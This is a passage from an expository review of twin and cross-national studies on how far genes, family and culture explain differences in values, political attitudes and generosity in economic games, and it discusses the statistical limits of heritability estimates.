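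| Adults: concern for future generations | 9% | 17% | 74% |

The two rows of averages for German children come from the same sample, reported in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, 2016). Average heritability was 26 percent when the researchers scored eight values separately, but 44 percent when they combined them into two dimensions, self-enhancement versus self-transcendence and conservation versus openness. Measurement error probably explains part of the gap, since correcting the eight estimates for unreliable answers raised their average to 37 percent.

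The last row comes from *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency* (Faßbender, Wiebe and Bates, 2019), a study of 756 pairs in a nationally representative sample. It measured generativity, the wish to guide future generations and leave them something of worth, which is close to a value although it isn't one of Schwartz's ten. The published coefficients are 0.30 for genes, 0.41 for the shared environment and 0.86 for the non-shared environment. The confidence interval for genes included zero. Squaring the coefficients gives shares of variance, so the shared environment accounts for 17 percent. This suggests that the shared environment can matter for some traits one might call values, even in adults. Faßbender and colleagues also point out that twin research has covered few places, with no substantial studies even of cognitive ability in India, China or Africa.

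Studies of DNA have so far added little on values. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) calculated a polygenic score for 81 students at Cardiff University. The score added up the small effects of many gene variants linked to neuroticism, a tendency to be tense and moody. Its correlations with the ten values rose and fell around the circle roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts, but the sample was tiny. The score explained about 5 percent of the variance in the students' own neuroticism (a correlation of 0.22), compared with 0.6 percent in the much larger study that produced the score. This eightfold difference suggests that chance played a part.

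### Why parents seem to matter so little

Psychologists have long known that children's values resemble their parents' values, and have usually credited upbringing. Twins alone cannot test this, so Kandler and colleagues also included 388 mothers and 249 fathers of 399 pairs of twins. A parent and child share half of the genes that vary between people. If a trait's heritability is 0.47, and all of it comes from additive effects, genes alone should make parent and child correlate at about 0.24, or slightly more if the two parents have similar values. A higher correlation would suggest that parents also pass on values by teaching or example.

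For the dimension from self-enhancement to self-transcendence, heritability was 0.47, and the correlations between parents and children, corrected for age and sex, lay between 0.11 and 0.22. There was no excess for teaching to explain. Across the eight values, transmission from parents through the environment accounted for an average of 1 percent of the variance. (That the correlations came out lower than genes alone would predict may be because the children were about nine and their parents about forty, and different genes could matter at those ages.)

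Twito and Knafo-Noam discuss the possible discrepancy between this result and research on value socialisation, along with the interplay of genes and environment. Kandler and colleagues also reject the idea that parents are unimportant, and they describe several ways upbringing could matter without appearing in the estimate. Parents who dislike change may choose to live among conservative people, which affects their children's values as well as their own. Children with different temperaments may draw different reactions from the same parents, and much of the effect will appear as genetic in the model. Siblings can also react differently to the same upbringing, as in Gusev's example of the divorce.

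These suggestions all concern differences between children. To explain what the children have in common, Kandler and colleagues also suggest that parents may teach that some values matter more than others, especially those a society needs to function. Benevolence helps people live together, while the pursuit of power causes conflict. If parents across Germany teach this, parents and children should both rate benevolence high and power low, and they did. On the six-point scale, one group of twins gave benevolence an average of 4.75 and power 2.38. Their mothers gave 4.61 and 2.43, and their fathers 4.49 and 3.03.

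This ranking corresponds to *m* in the obedience example and does not affect the twin correlations. The averages do not establish that socialisation produced the ranking, though Kandler and colleagues treat them as evidence for it. People would give the same ratings if they were disposed from birth to care about their friends and relatives more than about giving orders.

### What the questionnaires leave out

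Shared values drop out when researchers subtract the mean, but some are already lost when they choose the items. Schwartz and his followers group items by how their ratings correlate, and an item that everybody rates the same correlates with nothing, so it would have no position on the circle. For example, the questionnaires contain no item on whether parents may sell their children, a question on which most societies today would probably agree almost completely.

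Schwartz's questionnaires still include items that most people endorse strongly, such as helping those around them. The documented reasons for excluding items from the scores are mostly something other than widespread agreement. For example, according to Smallenbroek and colleagues, "true friendship" could belong to any of six values, and "self-respect" to any of four. For the widely endorsed items, the twin study measures differences in degree. The nine-point scale of the Schwartz Value Survey has one point for opposing a value (−1), one for finding it unimportant and seven for degrees of importance. Whether a twin rates honesty 5 or 6 contributes to the heritability estimate, but the fact that hardly anyone chooses −1 does not.

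Centring preserves the order of people's priorities, but it also discards information about how strongly they hold their values overall. If a religious revival led everyone in a country to rate every value one point higher, the raw averages would rise by a point but the centred averages would not change. If the revival raised only benevolence, one of eight equally weighted values, by one point, the centred score for benevolence would rise by 7/8 of a point and the other seven would each fall by 1/8, even though nobody cared less about them than before.

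The German study reports both raw and centred scores, so readers can see how much variance centring removes. For one group of twins, centring reduced the variance of power by about a quarter and that of self-direction by 60 percent. Total variance across all eight values fell by nearly half. Much of the lost variance was probably noise from children who tend to give high ratings, and removing that makes sense. Some of it may have been real, since people can differ in how much they value things overall. The Israeli study went further than centring by requiring each child to place two pictures in the top category, four in the next, eight in the middle, four below that and two at the bottom. Every child's average was therefore exactly 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the study could not detect whether upbringing made children value everything more.

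The wording of the items also leaves out cultural content, because Schwartz's values are abstract. Tradition means respect for the customs of one's own culture or religion, whatever they are. A devout Catholic and a devout Jew can therefore have identical scores for tradition while disagreeing about what to eat, when to rest and whom to worship. When Uzefovsky and colleagues adapted the cartoon about helping others for Israeli children, they replaced the cross on the first-aid kit with a Star of David. This was sensible, because they wanted to measure helpfulness, not religion. But the resulting scores describe how much children care about broad goals, with many of the cultural particulars removed beforehand.

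### The same values across countries

Twin studies compare people with the average of their own country. Surveys across many countries can compare these averages, so they capture some of what twin studies miss. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) used three data sets with about 169,000 respondents in total: the Schwartz Value Survey, answered by students and teachers in 67 countries; the Portrait Values Questionnaire, answered by representative samples in 19 European countries; and the World Values Survey, which asked representative samples in 62 countries about their beliefs and attitudes on many subjects.

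Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement. People everywhere agreed that values to do with autonomy, close relationships and competence were important. Only conformity showed the pattern expected of a value that each culture defines for its members. (Obedience, the value in the example of Arden and Belmont, is a conformity item.) Fischer and Schwartz ruled out that the agreement came from habits of answering, or from people comparing themselves with their compatriots instead of with the whole world. They took the results as "refuting strong claims that culture determines values".

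Other researchers express the differences between countries as a single number borrowed from population genetics, the fixation index (FST). Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, explain it as the variance between groups divided by the total variance. A value near 0 means that each group is about as varied as the whole population, and a value near 1 means that members of each group are alike and nearly all the variation is between groups. The cultural version compares how common an answer is in each group, instead of how common a gene variant is.

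Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated cultural FST from the World Values Survey answers of 170,247 people in 85 nations between 2005 and 2014. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* gives their range for pairs of countries as 0.10 to 0.20. Some pairs are closer than that. *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence* uses the same index for the home countries of foreign students at an American business school, and gives distances from the United States of 0.025 to 0.192.

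Arden and Belmont would have an FST of 0.80, because 400 of their total variance of 500 lies between them. The FST between real countries is far lower. If two countries have the same internal variance and contribute equal numbers of people, an FST of 0.20 means their averages are one within-country standard deviation apart, compared with four at an FST of 0.80. A randomly chosen person from the country with the higher average would outscore one from the other country about 76% of the time, compared with 99.8% at an FST of 0.80.

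Genetic differences between human groups are even smaller. *Human large-scale cooperation* puts cultural FST at about ten times the relevant genetic estimates. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath had earlier compared the two for neighbouring countries, also using the World Values Survey, and found far greater differences between groups in culture than in genes. They say there are good reasons to think their cultural estimates are too low, in a passage quoted in Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis*.

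The comparison makes it less likely that genes explain the differences in values between countries, but does not rule this out. A genetic FST is an average over many parts of the genome, and a few variants that affect values could differ more than the average. That explanation would require evidence that natural selection had pushed those variants apart. A cultural explanation relies only on obvious differences between neighbours across a border, who go to different schools, watch different television and hear different sermons.

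We can now estimate roughly what a twin study of the whole world would find. Twin studies of well-being find virtually no effect of the shared environment, but they all compare twins within countries, so they leave out differences between national averages. To include those differences, Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Well-Being*, simulated twins for the global population using national means and standard deviations and known heritabilities.

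Suppose that 15 percent of the variance in values lies between countries, a figure from the middle of the range for pairs of countries. Suppose also that twins within every country resemble the German children, with 26 percent of the variance due to genes, 8 percent to the shared environment and 65 percent to the non-shared environment. Differences within countries then make up 85 percent of the total variance, so the genetic share falls to 0.85 × 26 = 22 percent. Twins nearly always grow up in the same country, so differences between countries count as shared environment, which rises to 15 + 0.85 × 8 = 22 percent. The non-shared environment falls to 55 percent. The shared environment therefore rises from less than a third of the genetic share to equal it. These inputs come from different questionnaires, and the result is only an illustration.

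### If most of the variance lies within countries

The figures support the objection that culture matters less than anthropologists claim. If 80 or 90 percent of the variance in values lies within countries, then knowing somebody's country tells us little about that person's values. On this view, the example of Arden and Belmont is logically possible but has little to do with the real world.

Countries can differ in important ways even when FST, the share of the total variance that lies between them, is low. Suppose 70 percent of the people in one country say that a wife should obey her husband and 30 percent in another. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the variance between the countries is 0.2² = 0.04, and FST is 0.04/0.25 = 0.16. So 84 percent of the variance lies within the countries, yet they would vote opposite ways in a referendum. A question that 36 percent of one country and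 4 percent of the other agree with gives the same FST, although neither country has a majority in favor. Beheim and Bell warn that the mathematics doesn't determine whether a given FST is large or small, and that its meaning depends on what people are doing together. Where everyone must follow the same rule, as in driving, it matters a great deal which rule has the majority.

Small differences also add up over many questions. With an FST of 0.10, the best guess from one answer on a continuous scale correctly identifies which of two countries a person comes from about 63 percent of the time. Ten independent answers would raise this to 85 percent, and forty to 98 percent. Real answers overlap, so accuracy still rises with more questions, but by less. Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, trained models to classify people's countries from their World Values Survey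 answers, and reproduced the cultural distances from the United States and China that earlier researchers had calculated by other methods.

Only part of the variance within a country reflects lasting differences between people. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* followed 10,860 people in the Netherlands over 11 years. Differences between people accounted for between 45 percent (for hedonism) and 59 percent (for conformity) of the variance. The rest was variation in the same person's answers over time, either because their values changed or because they answered inconsistently. If 15 percent of the variance in a single survey lies between countries, and half of the remaining 85 percent is this within-person variation, then countries account for about 26 percent of the lasting differences.

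A good part of the variation within countries is also cultural. People learn different things in different regions, classes and congregations, and *Human large-scale cooperation* reports cultural FST values of up to 0.12 between groups inside one country, more than the distance between the United States and its nearest neighbours on the index. Uzefovsky and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which religious people in 15 countries, whether Christian, Jewish or Muslim, gave more weight to conservation and less to openness than others did, and they ask whether religion teaches these values or attracts people who already hold them. The variance between countries therefore doesn't capture all of culture's share, but we can't attribute all the remaining variance to culture either.

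Even with all these corrections, a worldwide survey measures culture's influence only through differences. It can detect a norm that is universal in Belmont and absent in Arden, which a twin study in Belmont would miss, but not one that every society teaches. If schools and parents in all 85 nations were equally successful in teaching people to keep promises, the cultural FST for keeping promises would be zero, as it would if people kept them by instinct.

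It is partly fair to object that this reply would leave culture a large role whatever the surveys found. If people could learn any priorities from their culture, we would expect some countries to put power first and benevolence last, much as languages use different words for the same thing. Fischer and Schwartz found nothing like this. Their results are evidence that something limits which priorities a society develops, and they count against the view that values are arbitrary conventions.

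But the limit need not be innate. Schwartz's theory traces values to people's biological needs, the requirements of getting along with others, and the demands of keeping a society going. Only the first is plainly biological. A society whose members didn't care about each other's welfare would soon be in trouble, so every society that lasts may have to teach benevolence to each new generation. Countries can also agree because they have learned from one another. The populations in these surveys nearly all live under states, with schools, markets and religions that have spread over whole continents, and the students and teachers who answered the Schwartz Value Survey have even more in common. Each of these explanations predicts high agreement across countries, so a variance between countries close to zero is consistent with all of them.

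Studies that follow countries over time can still miss changes the countries share if researchers measure only how far apart they are. *Worldwide divergence of values* tracks 40 questions in 76 countries across waves of the World Values Survey, and for each question calculates the standard deviation of the countries' averages. This is the right way to find out whether countries are growing apart, but a shift of the same size in all 76 would change only the averages.

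## Political and religious attitudes: twin studies of leaning, party and church

Questions about politics and religion name particular laws, parties and churches, so they capture much of the cultural detail that Schwartz's questionnaires leave out. In the best-known early study, published in 1986, the geneticists Nicholas Martin and Lindon Eaves and their colleagues examined the social attitudes of more than 4,500 pairs of twins (Pincock, *Are politics in your DNA?*). Australian twins answered 50 short questions that yielded a conservatism score. According to Feldman and Ramachandran (2018), in *Missing compared to what?*, genes accounted for 56 percent of the variance among men and 69 percent among women, and culture for none. A British sample answered 40 questions that yielded a radicalism score. There, genes accounted for 72 percent of the variance among men but only 24 percent among women,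 and culture accounted for another 12 percent among women. The genetic share was higher for women in the Australian sample but higher for men in the British one, which is a reason not to rely on any one of these figures.

### Leaning and party in Virginia

Few political scientists took notice until Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005), in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, analysed data that Eaves and others had collected from American twins, most of them in Virginia. The twins had answered a version of the Wilson-Patterson inventory, which asks people whether they agree, disagree or are uncertain about words or short phrases such as "death penalty" and "school prayer". About 2,650 identical pairs and 1,750 same-sex fraternal pairs responded to each of the 28 items.

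On average, A was 32 percent, C was 16 percent and E was 53 percent. A was larger than C for all but four phrases: abortion, gay rights, living together (outside marriage) and "liberals". Alford and colleagues also scored each twin on an index from −28 to +28, adding one point for every conservative answer and subtracting one for every liberal answer. Identical twins correlated at 0.65 on this index and fraternal twins at 0.43, which put A at 43 percent and C at 22 percent. Both are higher than the averages for single phrases, partly because random errors tend to cancel out when researchers add up many answers.

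The results were different when the same people said which party they belonged to. Identical twins correlated at 0.55 and fraternal twins at 0.48, so by the usual formulas A was only 14 percent and C was 41 percent. But "Republicans" and "Democrats" were also among the 28 phrases, and twins' reactions to these two, with an average A of 31 percent and C of 17 percent, were similar to their reactions to the others. Genes therefore seem to matter more than family for whether a person likes the Republicans, but less than family for whether that person is a Republican.

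Alford and colleagues had predicted this from earlier research on religion, including a 1990 study by Eaves, Martin and Andrew Heath. Genes had more influence than parents' views on how often people went to church, whether they believed in heaven, and how strictly they kept the Sabbath, but hardly any on which church they belonged to. Children of Methodists tend to become Methodists because their parents raise them as Methodists.

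Party and church, like native language, contribute to the shared-environment estimate (C) only where the sample includes more than one party, church or language. Where nearly everyone belongs to one church, parents may work just as hard to raise their children in it without adding anything to C.

Ideology has been moderately heritable in other countries too. ScienceNordic reported that Hatemi, Robert Klemmensen and their co-authors pooled nine studies with over 12,000 twin pairs from Australia, Hungary, Denmark, Sweden and the United States. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* (Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg, 2015) gives the weighted averages, which are close to Virginia's.

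| | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology, five democracies | 40% | 18% | 42% |
| Conservatism index, Virginia | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| Single phrases, Virginia (average) | 32% | 16% | 53% |
| Feelings about the two parties, Virginia | 31% | 17% | 52% |
| Party affiliation, Virginia | 14% | 41% | 45% |

### Where the sides come from

One of the 28 phrases was "busing", the American policy of sending pupils to schools outside their neighbourhoods to end racial segregation. Opinions on it were 26 percent heritable, although the policy was only a generation or two old. In 2010 Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues, in *Not by Twins Alone*, pointed out that this is far too short a time for genes specific to the issue to evolve. They suggested that genes affect more general dispositions, such as how people perceive outsiders or react to threats. These dispositions influence opinions on a policy through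 the way people in a particular culture talk about it.

*Great minds think different*, an article about gene editing, summarises a similar account by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Genes influence personality, personality leads people into different lives, and people then adopt whichever available ideology suits the life they have had. Their society determines which ideologies are available. Identical twins who dislike disorder and trust established institutions might well have voted Republican and favoured school prayer if they lived in Virginia in the 1980s. In a country where a socialist party had been in power for decades, the same temperament might have made them loyal socialists. In line with this account, Hatemi and colleagues mention evidence that how strongly people identify with a party is highly heritable, whichever party it is.

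Researchers have to adapt even the questionnaire to local culture. The full Wilson-Patterson inventory has 50 phrases, among them "royalty", "pajama parties" and "computer music", and researchers usually drop or reword some of them. Where the Virginians read "segregation", for example, the Australians read "apartheid". Alford and colleagues compared twelve phrases that were the same or similar in the two countries and found an average heritability of 32 percent in Virginia and 31 percent in Australia. Single phrases could still differ a good deal, as "socialism" did, with an A of 35 percent and a C of 7 percent in Virginia but an A of 14 percent and a C of 31 percent in Australia. Alford and colleagues suspect that the word was closer to a party label in Australia. If so, the heritability of people's reactions to a word depends on what the word means where they live.

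Alford and colleagues also hoped that genes would explain why politics divides into left and right in so many countries and periods. This is more reasonable than using heritability to explain a norm that everyone shares, because a division between left and right is a difference between people. However, the twin studies do not establish that genes explain the division. A heritability of about 0.3 in both Virginia and Australia could come from different genes in each place, or from the same genes favouring the left in one and the right in the other. To support the idea, researchers would have to show that the same gene variants are associated with similar positions in many societies.

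### Authoritarianism and social dominance

Psychologists also study two attitudes that are less tied to current issues. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for obedience, tradition and punishing rule-breakers. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to rank above others. In *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* (2024), Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues measured both in Norwegian twins born between 1945 and 1960, including 708 complete pairs.

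Authoritarianism and social dominance were about equally heritable, at 32 and 30 percent. The shared environment accounted for 30 percent of the variance in authoritarianism (95 percent confidence interval 15 to 44 percent) but only 2 percent of the variance in social dominance (0 to 16 percent). The twins were about 65 years old on average, so most had presumably left their parents' homes more than 40 years earlier. The authoritarianism result therefore counts against the view that the effects of upbringing on adults' attitudes always fade. However, the effect may be limited to women, since the twin correlations suggested a shared environment effect for them but not for men, and Kleppesto and colleagues say that it needs replicating.

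*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) describes an earlier German study that offers a partial check. That study reduced measurement error by combining people's own answers with ratings from others who knew them. For authoritarianism, identical twins correlated at 0.88 and fraternal twins at 0.60, which by the formulas gives an A of 56 percent and a C of 32 percent. For social dominance, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.62, giving an A of 8 percent and a C of 58 percent. The results from both countries indicate that the shared environment matters for authoritarianism, but they conflict completely on social dominance.

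Authoritarianism is the closest of these traits to the belief in obedience that separated Arden from Belmont. A C of 30 percent means that Norwegian families differ in ways that give twins similar views on obedience and tradition. It does not include what all Norwegian homes and schools teach about obedience. Kleppesto and colleagues describe their sample as culturally homogeneous and note that estimates could differ in other cultures.

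### From adolescence to adulthood

Several studies have found that political attitudes become heritable only in adulthood. According to Schwabe and colleagues, Eaves and others compared twins from childhood to old age and found no sign of genetic influence on conservatism before the age of about 20. After that age, identical twins were clearly more alike than fraternal twins. Hatemi and colleagues report the same pattern in twins surveyed every two years through adolescence. Identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins until they left home.

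The usual explanation is that adults can choose their surroundings. A student can pick a university, friends and newspapers after years of hearing their parents' choice of radio station. *Great minds think different* cites a 2012 review by Hatemi and Rose McDermott for the idea that young adults seek out environments that match their dispositions once they can. If this is right, some of what people learn after leaving home counts towards A, such as the values that cautious people learn in a strict congregation they chose.

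Newer evidence does not fit the pattern so well. Kandler and colleagues studied 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27, and included many of the twins' parents and other siblings. Before analysing the data, they predicted that the genetic share of both authoritarianism and social dominance would increase with age, but neither share increased significantly. For authoritarianism, the effect of environments that twins share with each other but not with their other siblings did increase, from negligible at 15 to significant in the two older groups. They suggest that twins of voting age discuss politics with each other and with the same friends.

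The German study used only four questions for each attitude and may have been too small to detect a moderate increase in heritability. It also compared people born in different years, who may have differed for reasons other than age. Still, its results make it harder to treat the rise in heritability after adolescence as a general rule.

### Errors in the twin estimates

The formulas for A and C assume that mating is random, that environments are equally similar, and that the effects of genes and environments simply add together. When these assumptions are false, the estimates are wrong in predictable directions.

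| What actually happens | Estimate of A | Estimate of C |
|---|---|---|
| Spouses have similar attitudes | too low | too high |
| Identical twins have more similar environments | too high | too low |
| Gene variants have effects in combination | too high | too low |
| The effect of a home depends on the child's genes | too high | about right |
| Parents pass on both genes and a home that favour the same attitude | about right | too high |
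| People answer inconsistently | too low | too low |

Choosing a similar partner, which geneticists call assortative mating, is especially common in politics. Among thousands of couples in the Virginia data, Hatemi and colleagues found a correlation between spouses of 0.65 on the conservatism index, compared with 0.23 for height and practically zero for extraversion. Most of this similarity seems to come from people's choice of partner, since couples did not grow more alike over the years. When parents resemble each other genetically, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic variance. Suppose the true A is 50 percent, the true C is zero, and spouses have correlated at 0.40 for generations. Fraternal twins then share 60 percent of the genetic variance, and their correlation is 0.30 instead of 0.25. As a result, the formulas underestimate A at 40 percent and overestimate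 C at 10 percent.

Similarity between parents could explain part of the shared environment found in Norway. In the earlier German study, the twins' parents correlated at 0.45 on authoritarianism. If Norwegian parents were equally similar, correcting for this would raise the genetic share (A) of authoritarianism from 32 to about 39 percent and lower the shared-environment share (C) from 30 to about 23 percent. In Virginia, Alford and colleagues made this correction for the conservatism index, and A rose from 43 to 53 percent while C fell from 22 to 11 percent. Their conclusion that genes account for about half the variance in conservatism and the shared environment for only 11 percent relies on this correction, which they could make for only 304 pairs of twins.

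The possibility that identical twins have more similar environments than fraternal twins has caused the most argument, because it would make A too high. Defenders reply that identical twins whose parents mistake them for fraternal twins are still more alike than real fraternal twins, and that twins who see more of each other do not have more similar attitudes. They add that identical twins who grew up apart also resemble each other. Schwabe and colleagues cite a heritability of 56 percent for conservatism from a Minnesota study of such twins. Feldman and Ramachandran answer that separated twins often have similar environments, as when two branches of one extended family take them in. Separated twins also usually grow up in the same country.

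Hatemi and colleagues also tested whether fraternal twins agree more than ordinary siblings do. Fraternal twins are genetically no more alike than other siblings, so they should agree more if similar treatment makes twins' politics more similar. The effect of being twins was significant in only 6 of 56 tests. This is good evidence that sharing a birthday and a school year matters little for most attitudes. It is weaker evidence about treatment that only identical twins receive, because such treatment could have a large effect without making fraternal twins more alike than other siblings. Hatemi and colleagues acknowledge that the test is indirect.

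Alford and colleagues also ask why the heritability of party affiliation is so low if twin studies exaggerate heritability. The result for party shows that the method can produce a low estimate. But identical twins might well influence each other's opinions on the death penalty while both keep the party they grew up with, so the low estimate for party cannot rule out an exaggerated estimate for opinions.

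Combinations of gene variants may have inflated the twin estimates for personality, and they can do the same for attitudes. Suppose additive genetic effects account for 30 percent of the variance, combinations within genes for 20 percent (of which fraternal twins share a quarter) and the shared environment for 10 percent. Identical twins then correlate at 0.60 and fraternal twins at 0.30. The formulas give 60 percent for A, although all genetic effects total 50 percent, and zero for C. Hatemi and colleagues found little sign of such combinations in Virginia, where parents and children, siblings and fraternal twins were all roughly half as similar as identical twins. Kandler and colleagues found significant effects of combinations for authoritarianism but not for social dominance.

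It is harder to detect cases where the same home affects children differently because of their genes. A strict religious upbringing might make one child devout and a more rebellious child hostile to religion. Identical twins share both the home and the temperament, so they react alike. Fraternal twins share the home but only half of the genetic variance, so their reactions are half as similar. Additive genes produce the same pattern, so twin studies count the whole effect as A, even though it would disappear if all homes were the same. Schwabe and colleagues explain that the wording of questions can easily mislead researchers who look for such interactions. Changing "Do you like peanut butter?" to "Do you like peanut butter very much?" alters how many people say yes, which alone can hide an interaction or create a false one.

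Feldman and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza showed, with an early model of cultural inheritance, that parents' teaching can look like genetic inheritance in correlations between relatives. But in a twin study, teaching that affects both kinds of twins equally counts as shared environment (C). Teaching inflates the genetic estimate (A) only if it makes identical twins more similar than fraternal twins, for example because identical twins learn more from each other.

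Parents who pass on genes for an attitude often also provide a home that encourages it. Kandler and colleagues estimate that this overlap accounts for 17 percent of the variance in authoritarianism after correction for measurement error. This share cannot properly be assigned to either genes or environment, but a study of twins alone would count it as C.

Finally, people often answer the same question differently when asked again. Hatemi and colleagues measured this using nearly 4,000 Virginians who completed the questionnaire a second time about two years later. Inconsistency accounted for only 14 percent of the variance in opinions on school prayer, but for more than half of the variance in men's opinions on property tax. After correcting for inconsistency and for similarity between spouses, they estimated the heritability of the conservatism index at 58 percent for men and 34 percent for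 women. Their estimates for party affiliation were only 13 and 10 percent, but these were corrected only for similarity between spouses, because they had no second set of answers. Even after correction, not every estimate is believable. Opinions on living together came out as 40 percent heritable in men and 84 percent in women, a difference that is hard to explain.

### Missing heritability

Researchers can check these twin estimates with DNA. They test whether people with particular gene variants tend to score higher on a trait, and estimate how much of the variance all the measured variants explain together. The result is usually well below the twin estimate, a gap geneticists call "missing heritability". For intelligence, Feldman and Ramachandran compare a twin estimate of 54 percent with a DNA-based estimate of 20 percent. When researchers used the variants to predict scores in other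 samples, they explained at most 4.8 percent of the variance. For political ideology, the pooled study of five democracies also tested individual variants, and none reached statistical significance.

On one view, the missing part of the heritability is real but difficult to find. A typical behavioural trait involves very many genetic variants, each with an effect so small that only enormous samples can detect it. Schwabe and colleagues add that the studies of ideology used different questionnaires, and that the conservatism scale probably measures several things at once. A person who answers "uncertain" to "busing" may be undecided, may not care, or may not know what busing is. Kandler and colleagues' 2025 results suggest another explanation for the missing heritability of authoritarianism. If combinations of variants matter, twin studies will pick up their effects, but methods that add up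 the effects of single variants will miss them.

Feldman and Ramachandran argue instead that the twin estimates were too high to begin with, so less heritability is missing than it seems. They point to research on IQ. In the 1970s, the geneticist Newton Morton's group estimated the heritability of IQ at 75 percent and then 67 percent. In 1982, with more data and a different analysis, the group attributed 31 percent of the variation to genes and 42 percent to cultural inheritance.

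Economists have since added evidence for that view. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, used data on American twins to estimate the heritability of earnings, including the part that depends on which firm a person works for. This part appeared substantially heritable, but much less so when they left out twins who worked at the same firm. They warn that twins who influence each other can inflate heritability estimates for anything socially determined. Leaving out twins at the same firm may also have removed some real genetic similarity, since twins with the same talents might choose the same employer independently. Political opinions seem at least as open to a twin's influence as the choice of a job, although the finding that closer contact does not make twins' attitudes more similar counts against a large effect.

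Settling this dispute will change how much of the variation in political attitudes researchers attribute to genes, but it will not show how much of people's politics comes from the culture they share. The median twin in Virginia scored between +2 and +3 on the conservatism index. If every twin's score were shifted by the same amount, so that the median was −20, the twin correlations would be unchanged. DNA studies have the same limitation. When researchers fit an equation that predicts people's scores from their gene variants, the constant term includes whatever everyone in the sample has learned, along with the effects of any genes that everyone has. With a larger sample, researchers could estimate the constant more precisely, but they still could not separate what people had learned from what they had inherited.

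## Prosocial behaviour: twin studies and the same games in different societies

Questionnaires about politics record people's opinions, but not what they do when acting on an opinion means giving something up. To study prosocial behaviour, meaning acts that benefit other people, economists have volunteers play simple games for real money. Twins have played these games in Sweden, the United States and Japan, and so have foragers, herders and farmers in small, remote societies. Researchers can therefore use the same actions to compare differences within a society with differences between societies.

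### The games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if not, neither gets anything. They play only once, so a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. *The Ultimatum Game* (2007) reports that people almost never play this way. Proposers tend to offer about half, and responders refuse most offers below 20 percent.

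The dictator game removes the responder's power to refuse, so one player decides how much to give. Comparing it with the ultimatum game helps separate generosity from fear of refusal. In the trust game, the first player can send money to the second, the experimenter multiplies the amount, and the second player decides how much to return. The amount sent measures trust, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among them. Each player earns most by contributing nothing, but the group earns most if everyone contributes everything.

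### Twins who played the games

In 2007 Björn Wallace, David Cesarini and colleagues published a twin study of the ultimatum game, using responders from the Swedish Twin Registry. Cesarini and others later studied the trust game in Sweden and the United States, and giving to strangers in a modified dictator game. In *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* (2015), Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues summarise these results and add a public goods game with Japanese twins. Another twin study, *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis*, estimated what responders in the ultimatum game initially considered fair and how quickly they adjusted to a new norm.

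| | Genes | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing offers, Sweden | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| Trust, United States | 10% | 8% | 82% |
| Trust, Sweden | 20% | 12% | 68% |
| Trustworthiness, United States | 17% | 12% | 71% |
| Trustworthiness, Sweden | 18% | 16% | 66% |
| Giving to strangers | 31% | 0% | 69% |
| Contributing to a group, Japan, others' choices unknown | 6% | 5% | 89% |
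| Contributing to a group, Japan, others generous | 13% | 10% | 78% |
| Responders' initial idea of a fair offer | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Responders' speed in learning a new norm | 25% | 10% | 65% |

The shared-environment figures for the trust game are what remains after subtracting the genetic and unique-environment shares from the total. Both these figures and the genetic shares are small, so it would be hard to conclude from this game that genes matter and families do not.

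Heritability estimates also depend on whether researchers keep C, the shared environment, in the model. If C looks small, they often drop it and keep only A and E, which attributes all the resemblance between twins to genes. Dropping C raises the heritability of trustworthiness in Sweden from 18 to 32 percent, and that of the speed of learning a new norm from 25 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0 to 55) to 36 percent (13 to 55). The second interval is narrower only because the researchers assumed that C is zero, although the fuller model could not rule out a C of 46 percent. The 31 percent for giving probably also comes from a model without C, since nothing is left over for the shared environment. Cesarini (2010), in *Essays on genetic variation and economic behavior*, puts the genetic share of preferences for giving and risk at about 20 percent.

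The Japanese experiment is small but unusually informative. Hiraishi and colleagues brought 317 twins to a university in Tokyo and told them each would be in an anonymous group of four. Every player received 20 points, worth about 20 cents each, and could put any number into a pot that grew by 60 percent before the group divided it. The twins first decided how much to contribute without knowing what the others gave. They then said how much they would contribute if the others gave an average of 1 point, 2 points, and so on up to 20.

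With only 98 identical and 29 fraternal pairs usable, the estimates are very imprecise. The interval for the genetic share runs from 0 to 18 percent when the others' choices are unknown and from 1 to 31 percent when the others are generous. The statistical method doesn't allow negative shares, so the average estimate would be above zero even if genes had no effect. When the others' choices were unknown, identical twins' contributions correlated at just 0.05.

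Such figures are low partly because a single decision in a game is a noisy measure of a person. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Genoeconomics* (Benjamin, Cesarini and colleagues, 2012) reports that most twin studies of economic preferences find heritabilities of 20 to 30 percent, with little effect of the shared environment. When researchers asked some twins the same questions about risk twice and corrected for inconsistent answers, the estimated heritability of risk attitudes rose to between 40 and 50 percent. The same correction might well raise the figures for generosity and trust.

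### Questionnaires, and children as they grow up

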